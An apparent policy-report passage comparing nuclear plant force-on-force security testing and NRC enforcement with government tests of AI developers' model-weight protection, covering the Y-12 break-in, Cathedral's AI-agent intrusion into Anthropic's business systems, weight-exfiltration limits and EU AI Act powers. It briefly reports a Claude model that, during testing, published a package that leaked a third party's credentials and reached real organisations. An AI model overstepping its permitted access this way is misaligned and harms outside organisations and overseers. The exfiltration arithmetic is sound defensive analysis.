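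The guard company also lost its contract because of the break-in. One company had maintained the cameras and alarms while another supplied the guards, and the inspector general found that this split had led to conflicting priorities. NNSA transferred the guard contract to B&W Y-12, the company that ran the site. It also gave that company 30 days to explain why it should keep its own contract, and B&W Y-12 removed three senior executives.

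Any later change of site operator is harder to attribute to the break-in. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 09* (2014) reported that companies were already competing for a new contract to run Y-12 together with Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas. NNSA responded to the break-in by adding the guard work to that contract, but it had planned to hold the competition anyway.

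### Outside reviews and slow repairs

The inspector general began an inquiry within days, and DOE's independent inspectors spent part of August and September at the site. The DOE Office of Inspector General later reported that one of these inspectors had noticed a copy of the next day's guard test in the patrol vehicle of the guard-force official escorting him. The inspectors suspended testing and rewrote the test. In 2004, the inspector general had already found that two members of Y-12's guard force saw computer simulations of four test scenarios in advance.

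DOE also led a review of its other sites with Category I material, which concluded that the weaknesses behind the break-in were concentrated at Y-12. NNSA cancelled planned cuts to the guard force there and began restoring stricter DOE security rules that it had replaced in 2010. In 2013 it reorganised its headquarters security office, then largely reversed the change a few months later. Some NNSA officials described the period to GAO as "chaotic".

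The uranium stayed at Y-12 after the break-in, and GAO still listed the site as Category I in 2014. NNSA's consolidation plan depended on Y-12, whose work included supplying uranium for naval reactors. NNSA had removed Livermore's material, but under a plan that predated the lab's failed test. Decisions about moving material seem to have depended more on whether another site could take over the storage and work than on how badly the guards had performed.

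Because the uranium was staying, the site had to repair its defences, and the repairs went slowly. Three years after the break-in, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that a new security system costing more than $50 million still relied on old sensors and wiring. Between May 2012 and July 2014, false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35% of the alarms operators handled in an average month. A review for the site estimated that a full repair would cost about $300 million, though NNSA said the true cost was unknown. The site planned to keep using extra staff to make up for the faults until the repair was funded.

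## Whether failing an exercise should carry a penalty

The company that ran Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lost part of its fee in the year its guards failed an exercise. Reactor owners have faced much smaller consequences. Every failed exercise from 2018 to 2025 led only to a Green finding, the NRC's least serious level, and in April 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a plan to stop treating a failure as a finding. The agency went further in 1998 and cancelled the exercises, but it brought them back within months.

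### The programme the NRC cancelled in 1998

In the 1990s the exercises were part of a programme called the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation, which had covered 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998. According to Lyman, 27 of those 57 plants (47%) lost, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Actual security may have been even weaker. GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) criticised exercises in which plants used more defenders than on a normal day, against attackers with no training in terrorist tactics.

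After the NRC cancelled the programme that summer, David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the evaluations, filed a formal dissent. Three colleagues from a regional office also objected, and the agency appointed a panel to consider their views. In *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View*, Gillespie, Ten Eyck and Beach explained why a plant that lost an exercise had faced almost no formal consequence. The regulations required plants to protect against the design basis threat, but the NRC's enforcement guidance treated each plant's approved security plan as the only basis for enforcement. A plant could therefore follow its plan exactly and lose the exercise without committing a violation the NRC could enforce. Any extra guards or changes of strategy were voluntary.

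The panel wanted the NRC to close this gap as soon as possible, but it also recommended stopping the exercises until the agency did. It was concerned that the improvements plants made for the exercises might amount to a "backfit", a new requirement on an existing plant, which the NRC would have to justify before imposing.

The panel's report was forwarded by memorandum on 4 November 1998, according to the NRC's list of the dissent papers. On the same day the NRC (1998) told the press that it was "misleading" to report that it had eliminated the only test of plants' defences, because inspections and the licensees' own compliance checks continued. This did not answer the dissenters' complaint that plants could comply with their plans and still lose. Six days later, with the dissent now public, the NRC (1998) announced that its chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, had reinstated the programme, starting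 with the 11 untested plants. Jackson also ordered a review of whether the regulations were adequate.

The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC observed. Orrik dissented again, calling the idea "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". The attacks of September 2001 ended that plan, but the commissioners approved one much like it in 2026.

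### What the commissioners decided in April 2026

King's February 2026 paper was partly a response to a May 2025 executive order that directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its oversight of reactors. The commissioners accepted much of the staff's advice in the paper but departed from it in several places. Safford recorded their decision on 2 April.

| Subject | Staff proposal | Commissioners' decision |
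|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels | Drop "effective" and "ineffective" | Approved; descriptions should be about learning and correcting weaknesses |
| Scenarios | Let licensees write them around targets, attack routes and attacker capabilities chosen by the NRC, which must approve the result | Approved |
| NRC-run exercises per inspection | Two | Rejected; keep one |
| NRC inspection of a separate licensee-run exercise | End it | Rejected; keep it |
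| After the 2026 to 2028 cycle | No change proposed | Added: the NRC observes one licensee-run exercise and stops running its own |

The approval covers the staff's proposal that losing an exercise should no longer be a finding in itself, although the memorandum does not mention findings. The memorandum requires the staff to present a plan for the move to licensee-run exercises by June 2028. Before then, the staff must talk to outside parties about any problems that plants could have when they stop using the attackers and laser equipment of the NRC-run exercises.

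As Lyman points out, the staff had not offered the commissioners the option of ending NRC-run exercises. The industry, through the Nuclear Energy Institute, had recommended it in July 2025 and again in September, according to the NRC's background paper. In September the institute added that, if the NRC refused, it would support letting licensees write detailed scenarios for the NRC to approve. The commissioners agreed to let licensees write the scenarios immediately, and to end NRC-run exercises from the end of 2028.

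The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) justifies the wider package largely on efficiency, since security inspections will take about half the resources they used to. Efficiency does little to explain why a loss should stop being a finding, because King estimated that this change would save about two hours of paperwork per case, and the NRC has recorded at most two losses a year since 2018. The case for the change depends on whether plants and inspectors would learn more from exercises if a loss were not a finding.

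### Simulation and the "win or lose" mindset

King is reasonably concerned that simulations and time-outs can skew a result, but artificial conditions can also favour the guards, as the extra defenders that GAO criticised must have done. An exercise that is too artificial to count against a plant when it loses should also count for little when it wins.

The artificiality of the exercises matters more now that each inspection has only one. King warned that the effects of simulation could count for too much in a single exercise, which was one reason for requesting two. The commissioners accepted King's doubts about the results but rejected the second exercise, which would have made the results more reliable.

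The other argument against labels is that they make people care too much about winning. Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's reactor regulation office, told Nuclear News that without labels both sides would concentrate on what they could gain from the exercise. He also expects licensees to make the scenarios more realistic, because they know their own plants better than the NRC does.

A label could distract a licensee from finding weaknesses. At the invented plant, the licensee might spend the weeks before the exercise arguing that the attackers should not be allowed to cut the power at the switchboard, instead of checking whether its guards could reach the diesel pump. But King's paper does not count such disputes or give an example of a weakness that went unnoticed because of one. King acknowledged that scenarios written by licensees could vary in quality and create a new kind of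 dispute with the NRC. Dropping the labels may therefore change what the two sides argue about without making them argue less.

Some of the confidence behind the changes comes from a belief that plants are already secure. According to E&E News' *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*, NRC Chair Ho Nieh described them as among the country's "most hardened and most well-protected industrial facilities". He may well be right, but much of the evidence comes from the exercises that the NRC plans to stop running.

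### Accountability and the public count

The staff treated the loss of accountability as a matter of perception. Licensees must still correct the weaknesses that exercises reveal, but inspectors can more easily overlook a failed exercise if it doesn't result in a finding.

The public could stop learning how many exercises the guards lose. King wrote that the annual report to Congress would need a new format because the NRC would no longer make formal decisions about outcomes. Section 170D still requires the agency to describe the results of each evaluation to Congress, but it doesn't require a public count of losses. Without that count, outsiders could not have known that the guards lost two of 33 exercises in 2025.

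The desire for a less competitive atmosphere is a weak reason to give up the count. The public totals have never included plant names, so they don't embarrass any particular company. The NRC could report how much of the target set the attackers disabled, such as "three of three pumps," without calling the result a failure. This would also bring near misses back into the count.

### Whether the change is lawful

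Lyman calls the industry's request "legally dubious", but his objection is to ending NRC-run exercises. Ending the pass or fail labels raises a different legal question. Section 170D does not require a label, a finding or a penalty, so the NRC is probably free to drop all three as long as it ensures that licensees correct material defects.

The move to observation is harder to defend. Section 170D requires the NRC to "conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises. The provision does not specify who must stage the attack, so the agency could argue that it still conducts the evaluation when a plant runs the exercise. But the NRC must also mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the result, and the licensee-run exercises it observes lack the safeguards it uses in its own, such as independent attackers.

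In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the planned exercises to professional wrestling and argued that the conflict of interest would violate the NRC's mandate from Congress. The NRC replied that moving from a pass/fail model to one focused on training would leave such concerns "significantly reduced" (Gardner, Reuters, 2026).

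The reply has some logic, because a plant has less reason to cheat on a test that nobody grades. The plant still has some reason to cheat, though, since a weakness the exercise reveals may be expensive to fix. The law requires only the mitigation that the commissioners consider "necessary and appropriate", which gives the NRC considerable discretion. The NRC's lawyers had no objection to King's package, but that package kept NRC-run exercises, so their clearance doesn't settle the question. Much will depend on whether the plan due in 2028 replaces the safeguards the NRC is giving up.

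### Whether the Green finding deterred anything

The NRC's enforcement programme is meant to deter violations and encourage licensees to find and correct them promptly, according to the agency's report for 2025. A Green finding is unlikely to have deterred much by itself, since it brought neither a fine nor closer oversight.

Plants lose exercises far less often than they did in the 1990s. Lyman estimates that five to ten per cent of plants now fail each year, which roughly fits most recent years, although the NRC recorded no losses in 2020 or 2024. We can't credit the improvement to the Green finding, because the NRC also tightened its requirements and tested plants more often after 2001. Results since 2018 don't help isolate the finding's effect either, because the NRC rated every loss Green, so there are no losses with a different rating to compare.

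The staff's complaint about a "win or lose" mindset suggests that licensees cared about the result, probably for reasons other than the colour of the finding. A loss meant expensive repairs, an awkward conversation with senior managers and, under the rules of January 2026, another exercise. If those were the reasons, removing the finding will change behaviour less than either side expects.

The NRC could have tested this by dropping the finding while still counting losses the same way. Because it is changing the labels, the scenarios and the finding at about the same time, a later rise or fall in recorded weaknesses will be very hard to interpret.

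### Investment in security

A company will spend more on security to avoid a penalty only if the expected saving is worth the cost. Suppose an extra guard post would cut a plant's chance of losing an exercise from 10% to 5%, and the NRC fined the plant $372,240 for each loss, the current maximum for a violation lasting one day. With one exercise every three years, the post would save the company an average of about $6,200 a year in fines. Staffing a post around the clock takes more than four full-time guards, so the saving would cover only a tiny part of the cost.

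If the post cost $500,000 a year, the fine would have to be $30 million per loss, about 80 times the maximum daily fine, for the post to pay for itself. Livermore's operator missed out on roughly $13 million, which is closer to that amount, though the exercise was only part of the reason.

In the 1990s, owners strengthened their plants' defences before the exercises, even though the NRC had little power to punish a plant for failing. This suggests that an NRC visit can encourage spending without a fine. The effect may not have lasted, since one of the dissenters told Gillespie and colleagues that some plants had dropped the added measures after the test. More frequent or less predictable visits might do more than a modest fine to keep such measures in place.

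According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the security rule that the NRC proposed in June would let plant owners replace their armed responders with local police. This could give companies a much larger financial incentive to cut security at the same time as a failed exercise comes to matter less to their record.

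### Candour after a loss

After an exercise, the NRC needs the licensee to explain honestly what went wrong. A heavy penalty for losing would discourage that. The invented plant had other guards repeat the run, which showed that its own strategy had caused the loss. If the loss might cost $30 million, the company would have good reason to blame the controllers instead and argue that the exercise was indeterminate.

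A Green finding creates much less pressure to do this, so removing it can improve candour only slightly. The NRC has published no evidence that Green findings made critiques less honest. Under the new approach, inspectors could still rate the contractors' fence as a separate deficiency, so a licensee that fully explained its loss might get a worse rating than one that blamed bad luck.

The NRC could reduce this problem by giving licensees clear credit for causes they identify after losing an exercise, as it already does for some White findings. It can also continue to punish false statements to inspectors, because that encourages licensees to be candid, while a penalty for losing discourages them.

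### Pressure to make the tests easier

A company can avoid a penalty for losing by improving its defences or by facing an easier attack. In the example above, the guard post cost $500,000 a year and halved the chance of a loss. If a few days of arguing for an easier scenario had the same effect, the company would save as much in fines at almost no cost. A larger fine makes such arguing more worthwhile. It also makes cheating more tempting, and at Y-12, members of the guard force had seen test scenarios in advance. A penalty for losing can therefore work only if the regulator keeps firm control of the attackers, the scenario and the scoring.

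However, removing the penalty does not stop the industry from opposing the exercises. According to Lyman, the industry pushed the NRC to end them in 1998 because the results were embarrassing, when a loss had almost no enforceable consequence. In 2025, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the agency to stop running them, after years in which every loss had been rated Green. Exercises are expensive to hold and can lead to expensive repairs, so plants have reasons to want fewer or easier ones whether or not a loss counts against them.

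The staff's other changes in 2026 also made the tests less demanding in some respects. King told the commissioners that the industry was developing the scoring method that caps the complexity of an attack, modeled on a Department of Energy system, to keep attacks "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". The staff also planned to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate, such as entry through unattended openings, and to assess them in other inspections. There are good practical reasons for both changes, since a very complicated scenario can produce a meaningless result. But the staff acknowledged that people might conclude the exercises no longer test the full threat.

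The NRC has reduced the consequences of losing an exercise while limiting the attacks and giving plants more control over them. Lighter consequences allow the regulator to send stronger attackers and expect more losses, which would have been a better choice because the exercises are meant to find weaknesses.

A penalty makes more sense for leaving a known weakness unrepaired than for failing the exercise itself. If an exercise shows that a fence blocks a guard's route, whether it still blocks the route six months later depends little on luck or simulation, and an easier exercise would not fix the problem. The licensee can avoid the penalty by making the repair.

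## What a failed test of weight protection shows and what to do first

A developer that fails a government's weight-protection test has to repair the weakness and find out whether someone has already stolen the model. Mock attackers at a nuclear plant only simulate destroying the cooling pumps, but testers who copy an AI model's weights out of a developer's network have beaten its real defences, and someone else may have used the same route before them.

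### A simulated loss and a working path

A licensee can blame a lost exercise on the simulation, for example on a time-out or on a controller who lost track of a guard. A developer would find this harder to argue, because it is clear whether the testers obtained the weights file. But if the government gave the testers an employee's password, their success shows the risk from a dishonest or careless employee and is weaker evidence about outsiders.

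The testers can try to take a stand-in instead of the weights, which avoids creating another copy to guard. The stand-in is a meaningless file that the developer stores beside the weights under the same access rules and monitoring. It should be as large as the real file, because taking a tiny text file would show only that the testers could reach the weights, not that they could move them out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, estimated that the weights of leading models took up terabytes, and noted that this makes copying easier to notice or prevent.

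After a failed test, a developer may not be able to tell whether real attackers have already used the same route, because a theft of weights may leave no visible trace. At a nuclear plant, the damage would be obvious. Stealing weights also saves the thief nearly all the cost of training. RAND cited an estimate of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, against less than half a cent to run it for a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The developer can't recall a copy once it has spread. According to RAND, copies of at least one leading model had already spread by 2024; it cites press reports of leaks from Meta and the French company Mistral.

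Those were leaks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only limited reassurance, since a careful thief would leave the developer no evidence of the theft. Dave Banerjee notes on the forum LessWrong (*Dave Banerjee's Shortform*) that an attacker who steals weights could lose future access, because developers would tighten security in response. An intruder therefore has good reason to stay hidden, and perhaps to wait for a better model before taking anything.

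Temporary protection is also harder for a developer to arrange. A plant can post an extra guard the same evening as a compensatory measure. A developer can often disconnect a server just as fast, but if the flaw is in purchased software, the developer has to wait for the supplier's fix, which may take months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects some improvements to be fairly quick with coordinated effort, but says securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years.

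### The five security levels

A nuclear plant must be able to defeat a defined attacker, called the design basis threat. No regulator has set an equivalent for model weights, but RAND's 2024 report provided a vocabulary for one by sorting defences into five security levels according to the attackers they could probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises the levels as follows.

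| Level | Attacks the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (plausibly, not certainly) |

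The highest security level, SL5, assumes a far more capable attacker than the lowest. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the leading developers.

A test result means little unless the government also reports which attacker the testers imitated. If a team with the resources of a criminal gang gets the weights, the developer has not reached SL3, and many other people could already have stolen them. If a team with the resources of a national intelligence agency needs six months to get them, the developer may still have better security than most of its competitors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to stopping crime syndicates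 and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

AI also changes who can carry out an attack of a given difficulty. Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, was now proposing a national effort to reach the top security level, and warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models would increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. A test that uses a small human team without AI agents would probably underestimate what such a team can do with them in late 2026.

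### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

The closest public case is a private test of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through third-party software, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for security flaws. Most of what the public knows comes from the *Washington Post*, which reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report and got a reply from Anthropic.

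Cathedral says its agents reached pay and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the agents did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. The agents did reach some business contacts and basic user account records, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

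Cathedral's draft describes a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible.

Both companies have a stake in how serious the incident looks. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business, and Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that at least three federal agencies have hired it. Anthropic would naturally prefer a small incident to a large one. The closest to an outside opinion came from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, who read the draft at the newspaper's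 invitation. Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though almost every company struggles with outside software connected to its systems. Anthropic's own *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises companies to ask suppliers how they are preparing for such attacks.

The 12-hour figure may also understate the work involved. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. The 12 hours probably cover only the approach that worked, so they are better evidence about the suppliers' software than about the defences Anthropic built itself.

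Cathedral's result is roughly equivalent to attackers at a nuclear plant getting through the fence and into the offices without disabling any pumps. The NRC would not call that exercise ineffective. The case shows a route into the company that its defenders had not closed, but it does not prove that someone could have taken Claude's weights. Nobody outside knows how much farther the route led, since Cathedral says it deliberately held back.

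The chat messages may matter more than the pay records. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on securing weights to the techniques that make models better. A thief could learn some of these techniques from a few lines of code or one overheard conversation. It is not public whether the messages contained any of them, but a developer can keep its weights safe and still lose some of the techniques it used to make them.

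### Preserving evidence and closing the path

After a failed test, a developer first has to preserve the evidence: login records, network records and copies of the affected machines as they were before any repairs. Without these, it cannot later tell the testers' activity from anyone else's. Routine deletion and hurried repairs can both destroy them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler adds a legal reason to keep them in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*: an incident can affect when a company must notify others and what it has to prove in later proceedings. Storing the records costs little, but copying a large system properly takes time, and delaying repairs until the copy is finished leaves the path the testers used open.

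Preserving evidence therefore comes only minutes before closing the path. *AI Model Theft*, an unofficial response guide, gives staff 15 minutes to start preserving evidence when they only suspect that someone is copying a model. If someone has actually reached the model files without permission, it tells them to contain the problem immediately. This seems about right. A developer can stop its systems from deleting records with one instruction, then close the path while colleagues copy the records.

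Closing the path may mean removing a permission, blocking a connection or turning a product off. This stops the next intruder from using the same path, but the disruption depends on who needed it. In the Cathedral case, Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It then disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix. Its sales and personnel staff presumably went without their usual tools until then, which is a modest disruption. Turning off a system used to train or run models would be far more disruptive.

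A closed path is easier to retest than an extra guard at a pump room door. The testers can try it again the same afternoon, without scheduling a second guard force or waiting weeks for a team of attackers. If they can't get through, the developer knows that this path is closed, but not whether another is open.

### Replacing credentials and searching for earlier theft

Next, the developer should replace every password, key and access token that the testers could have seen. Otherwise, an intruder who copied these earlier could use them to get back in. The path must be closed first, because an intruder who can still use it may steal the new credentials too. The work is tedious, and programs that rely on an old key stop running until someone gives them the new one, which could interrupt a training run.

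A list of exposed credentials can easily be too narrow. Lowenstein Sandler describes an incident, disclosed by Anthropic in July 2026, in which a Claude model put a software package in a public library during testing. Fifteen outside systems downloaded it during normal operation. One belonged to a security company, and the code sent that company's credentials elsewhere. The model had never accessed any of the fifteen systems directly and had no information that they existed, so a search limited to the machines it had accessed would have missed them all.

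The developer also has to search its records for signs of earlier intrusions, such as unexplained logins and outgoing transfers much larger than usual. The search takes weeks of skilled work and may show that someone has already broken in. It is the one step with no counterpart in the nuclear system, and probably the one a developer would be most tempted to cut short.

A search that finds no theft is stronger evidence the further back the records go. Suppose the path was open for 180 days, and that before searching, the investigators estimate a 10% chance that someone used it to steal the weights. Suppose also that a theft was equally likely on any of those days, and that the investigators would spot 80% of the thefts that fall within their records.

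| Records kept | Chance of spotting an earlier theft | Chance of theft after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 80% | 2.2% |
| 90 days | 40% | 6.3% |
| 30 days | 13% | 8.8% |

If a developer has only 30 days of records, finding no sign in them that someone exploited a flaw is weak evidence that nobody did. The 10% and the 80% are invented, but this holds whatever the true figures are. Anthropic said it had no evidence that anyone besides Cathedral had exploited the flaws in its suppliers' software. Outsiders can't judge how reassuring this is without knowing how long the flaws existed and what the company had recorded.

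Full records make it much easier to find incidents that the victims miss. In July, after its models had reached real organisations during security tests, Anthropic went through 141,006 test-run transcripts it had kept and found three such cases, according to UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic*. Two of the three organisations reportedly had no idea until Anthropic contacted them.

If the search finds a theft, the remaining steps cannot protect the stolen model. They are still worth taking to protect the next one, which the same thief will presumably want too.

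### Fewer copies and fewer people

Every extra copy of the weights must be defended, and forgotten copies are the most dangerous. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising RAND's work in *Picking AI's brain*, points out that additional copies may lack proper monitoring. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. A developer can delete such copies within days if it knows where they are, but finding them takes longer. Deleting them also means that researchers lose the convenience of working on their own machines. The investigators should save whatever they need from a laptop before anyone wipes it.

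Cutting the number of people with access to a model's weights limits how many employees an attacker could bribe, threaten or deceive. RAND listed this among the things developers could do right away, together with programmes against insider threats. It should disrupt work less than one might expect, because most uses of a model do not require free access to the full file, according to RAND's 2024 report. A researcher can usually send the model questions, or run an approved experiment on it, through an interface that makes copying difficult. People who study a model's internal workings, among others, do need fuller access, and their projects will slow down.

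Thiergart and colleagues would also require two people to authorise each critical operation on the most sensitive weights. This guards against a single corrupt administrator, but it means two people must be available even for a repair in the middle of the night.

### Limiting outgoing data

Because the files are so large, a developer can protect them by restricting how fast data leaves the servers that hold them. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an intruder controls the software and nobody has noticed. The arithmetic is simple. For a file of two terabytes:

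| Maximum outgoing rate | Shortest time to move the file |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years |

At the top rate a thief could finish during a meeting. At one megabit per second, defenders would have half a year to notice.

However, a model's answers have to leave as well. A popular service that sent out four million words a second, at about six bytes each, would need roughly 190 megabits per second. At that rate, a thief who could disguise the weights as answers would need less than a day to steal them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. They suggest reducing the traffic, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves. *Verifying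 LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* instead proposes checking that what leaves really is the model's output, with the aim of stretching a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

A tight limit is therefore a good emergency measure for a model that only the developer's staff use, but a poor one for a model with millions of customers. With the second kind, the developer could still set the limit just above normal traffic and investigate anything that reaches it, though customers might get slower answers at busy times.

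The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the catalogue of security controls on which Thiergart and colleagues built their standard. In one control, NIST already tells organisations to prevent data from being smuggled out and to "conduct exfiltration tests". It also recommends disconnecting external connections except when someone explicitly needs them, and watching for unusual volumes of traffic. But NIST wrote the control for information systems in general and lets each organisation decide how often to test. Its text does not prescribe a response to a failed test.

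### Moving the most capable weights to stricter isolation

Some weaknesses will remain after the first week, so the developer should move its most dangerous models somewhere those weaknesses don't expose them. Thiergart and colleagues describe the strictest version of such a place, a "weight enclave". It sits in a single building, inside a network with no outside connections, and its machines run only code that the developer has tested and signed. An intruder who took over an office computer or a supplier's sales software would find no connection to the weights.

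A developer cannot build an SL5 facility in response to a failed test, because the special buildings, hardware and staff have to be planned years ahead. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and even then it allows six months between deciding to switch to that level and operating at it. Current AI chips are a further obstacle because their makers' security guarantees do not cover physical attacks.

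A developer's quick options are more modest. It can move the weights to its best-protected existing site, or store them offline and stop using the model while they are there. After moving them, it must delete the old copy.

It should also test the new location before trusting it. According to IANS's *Anthropic's AI Models Hacked Three Organizations During Testing* (2026), Anthropic's incidents in July began with a test environment that had internet access by mistake. A developer with Anthropic's expertise can be wrong about whether a system is connected to the internet, so a diagram showing that the weights are isolated is not enough evidence that they are.

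Isolation restricts how a developer can work and use its models. An enclave has no public connection, so customers could not use a model inside it over the internet. Training spread across several sites might become infeasible, because large transfers would have to be made on encrypted drives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top levels of protection for research ideas to also limit remote work, travel and communication. A developer can justify such restrictions for a few models at most, so it should rank its models before a test rather than during the emergency.

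### Informing the government

Informing the government is the last step only because the developer will have more to report by then, and a first message should still go out within hours. If the government ran the test, it already knows that the testers got through, but the developer still needs to report what the search of the records has found, whether the path is closed, and which supplier's product was involved. Officials can warn other developers, who may well use the same product, and intelligence agencies may have seen signs of a theft that don't appear in the developer's own records. These reasons for reporting apply whether or not officials have the legal power to order the other steps.

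A description of a working attack path would be very useful to a thief, so the details should go to few people through a protected channel, as nuclear plants keep theirs in a protected file. Cathedral and Anthropic seem to have been reasonably careful about this. Cathedral told the supplier about the flaws and has not publicly named the supplier, and Anthropic notified federal officials. The draft report still circulated within the government and reached a newspaper the same month Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic.

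Candour also carries risks for the developer. An unnamed senior official, alarmed by how quickly Cathedral got in, compared what Anthropic holds to something close to nuclear weapons material. A company that expects this reaction may be tempted to report late or say little. If officials want to hear about an earlier theft while they can still act on it, they should treat a developer that reports promptly and fully much more leniently than one that left them to discover the problem themselves.

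## Who could impose consequences on an AI developer today

No AI law in the United States or the European Union prescribes what must happen if government testers show that a developer's model weights could be stolen, for example by copying a stand-in file stored beside them. The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. It can fine a developer for inadequate security and require it to withdraw a model from the European market. California can fine a developer for breaking its own published security promises. Several proposals would give US federal officials stronger powers, but Congress has not passed any of them. No AI developer holds a licence that a regulator could suspend, whereas the NRC can suspend a nuclear plant's licence.

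| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What could lead to a sanction | Strongest sanction | Could the government test weight protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Inadequate cybersecurity for a highly capable model | Fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal or recall | It can evaluate models, but has no express power to stage a break-in |
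| California's SB 53 | In force | Breaking a published framework, or failing to report an incident | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | An imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension of a model's development and use; $10 million a day for defiance | It could order an independent assessment |
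| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Proposal | Deploying a model without joining federal testing | At least $1 million a day | It could test the model itself |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal | An imminent catastrophic risk, shown to a court | Court order blocking the model | Independent evaluators would do the testing |

### The European Commission's powers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection. The Article does not define "adequate".

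A code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, fills in some of the Act's detail. The code is voluntary, but following it is a convenient way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state, so each developer writes much of its own equivalent of a nuclear plant's design basis threat. They must also report a theft of model weights within five days.

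The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. On 24 August its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the central issue was how developers stop humans or AI from stealing a model, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A developer that ignores a request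 can receive a second one and then a fine. The answers will show what defences a developer believes it has, but they won't establish whether those defences would stop a capable intruder.

It is less clear whether the Commission could order a mock attack. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and request access to the model for that purpose. The AI Office may use independent experts, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Officials could argue that they can't judge whether security is adequate without testing it. But a developer could reasonably object that Article 92 covers access the developer grants, while a mock attack tests whether someone can get access without permission.

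The AI Office would also need outside help. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and they have to examine every other kind of model risk too.

If a developer did fail a test, the Commission might find it easier to impose a fine than to order a specific repair. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request three kinds of measure:

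- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

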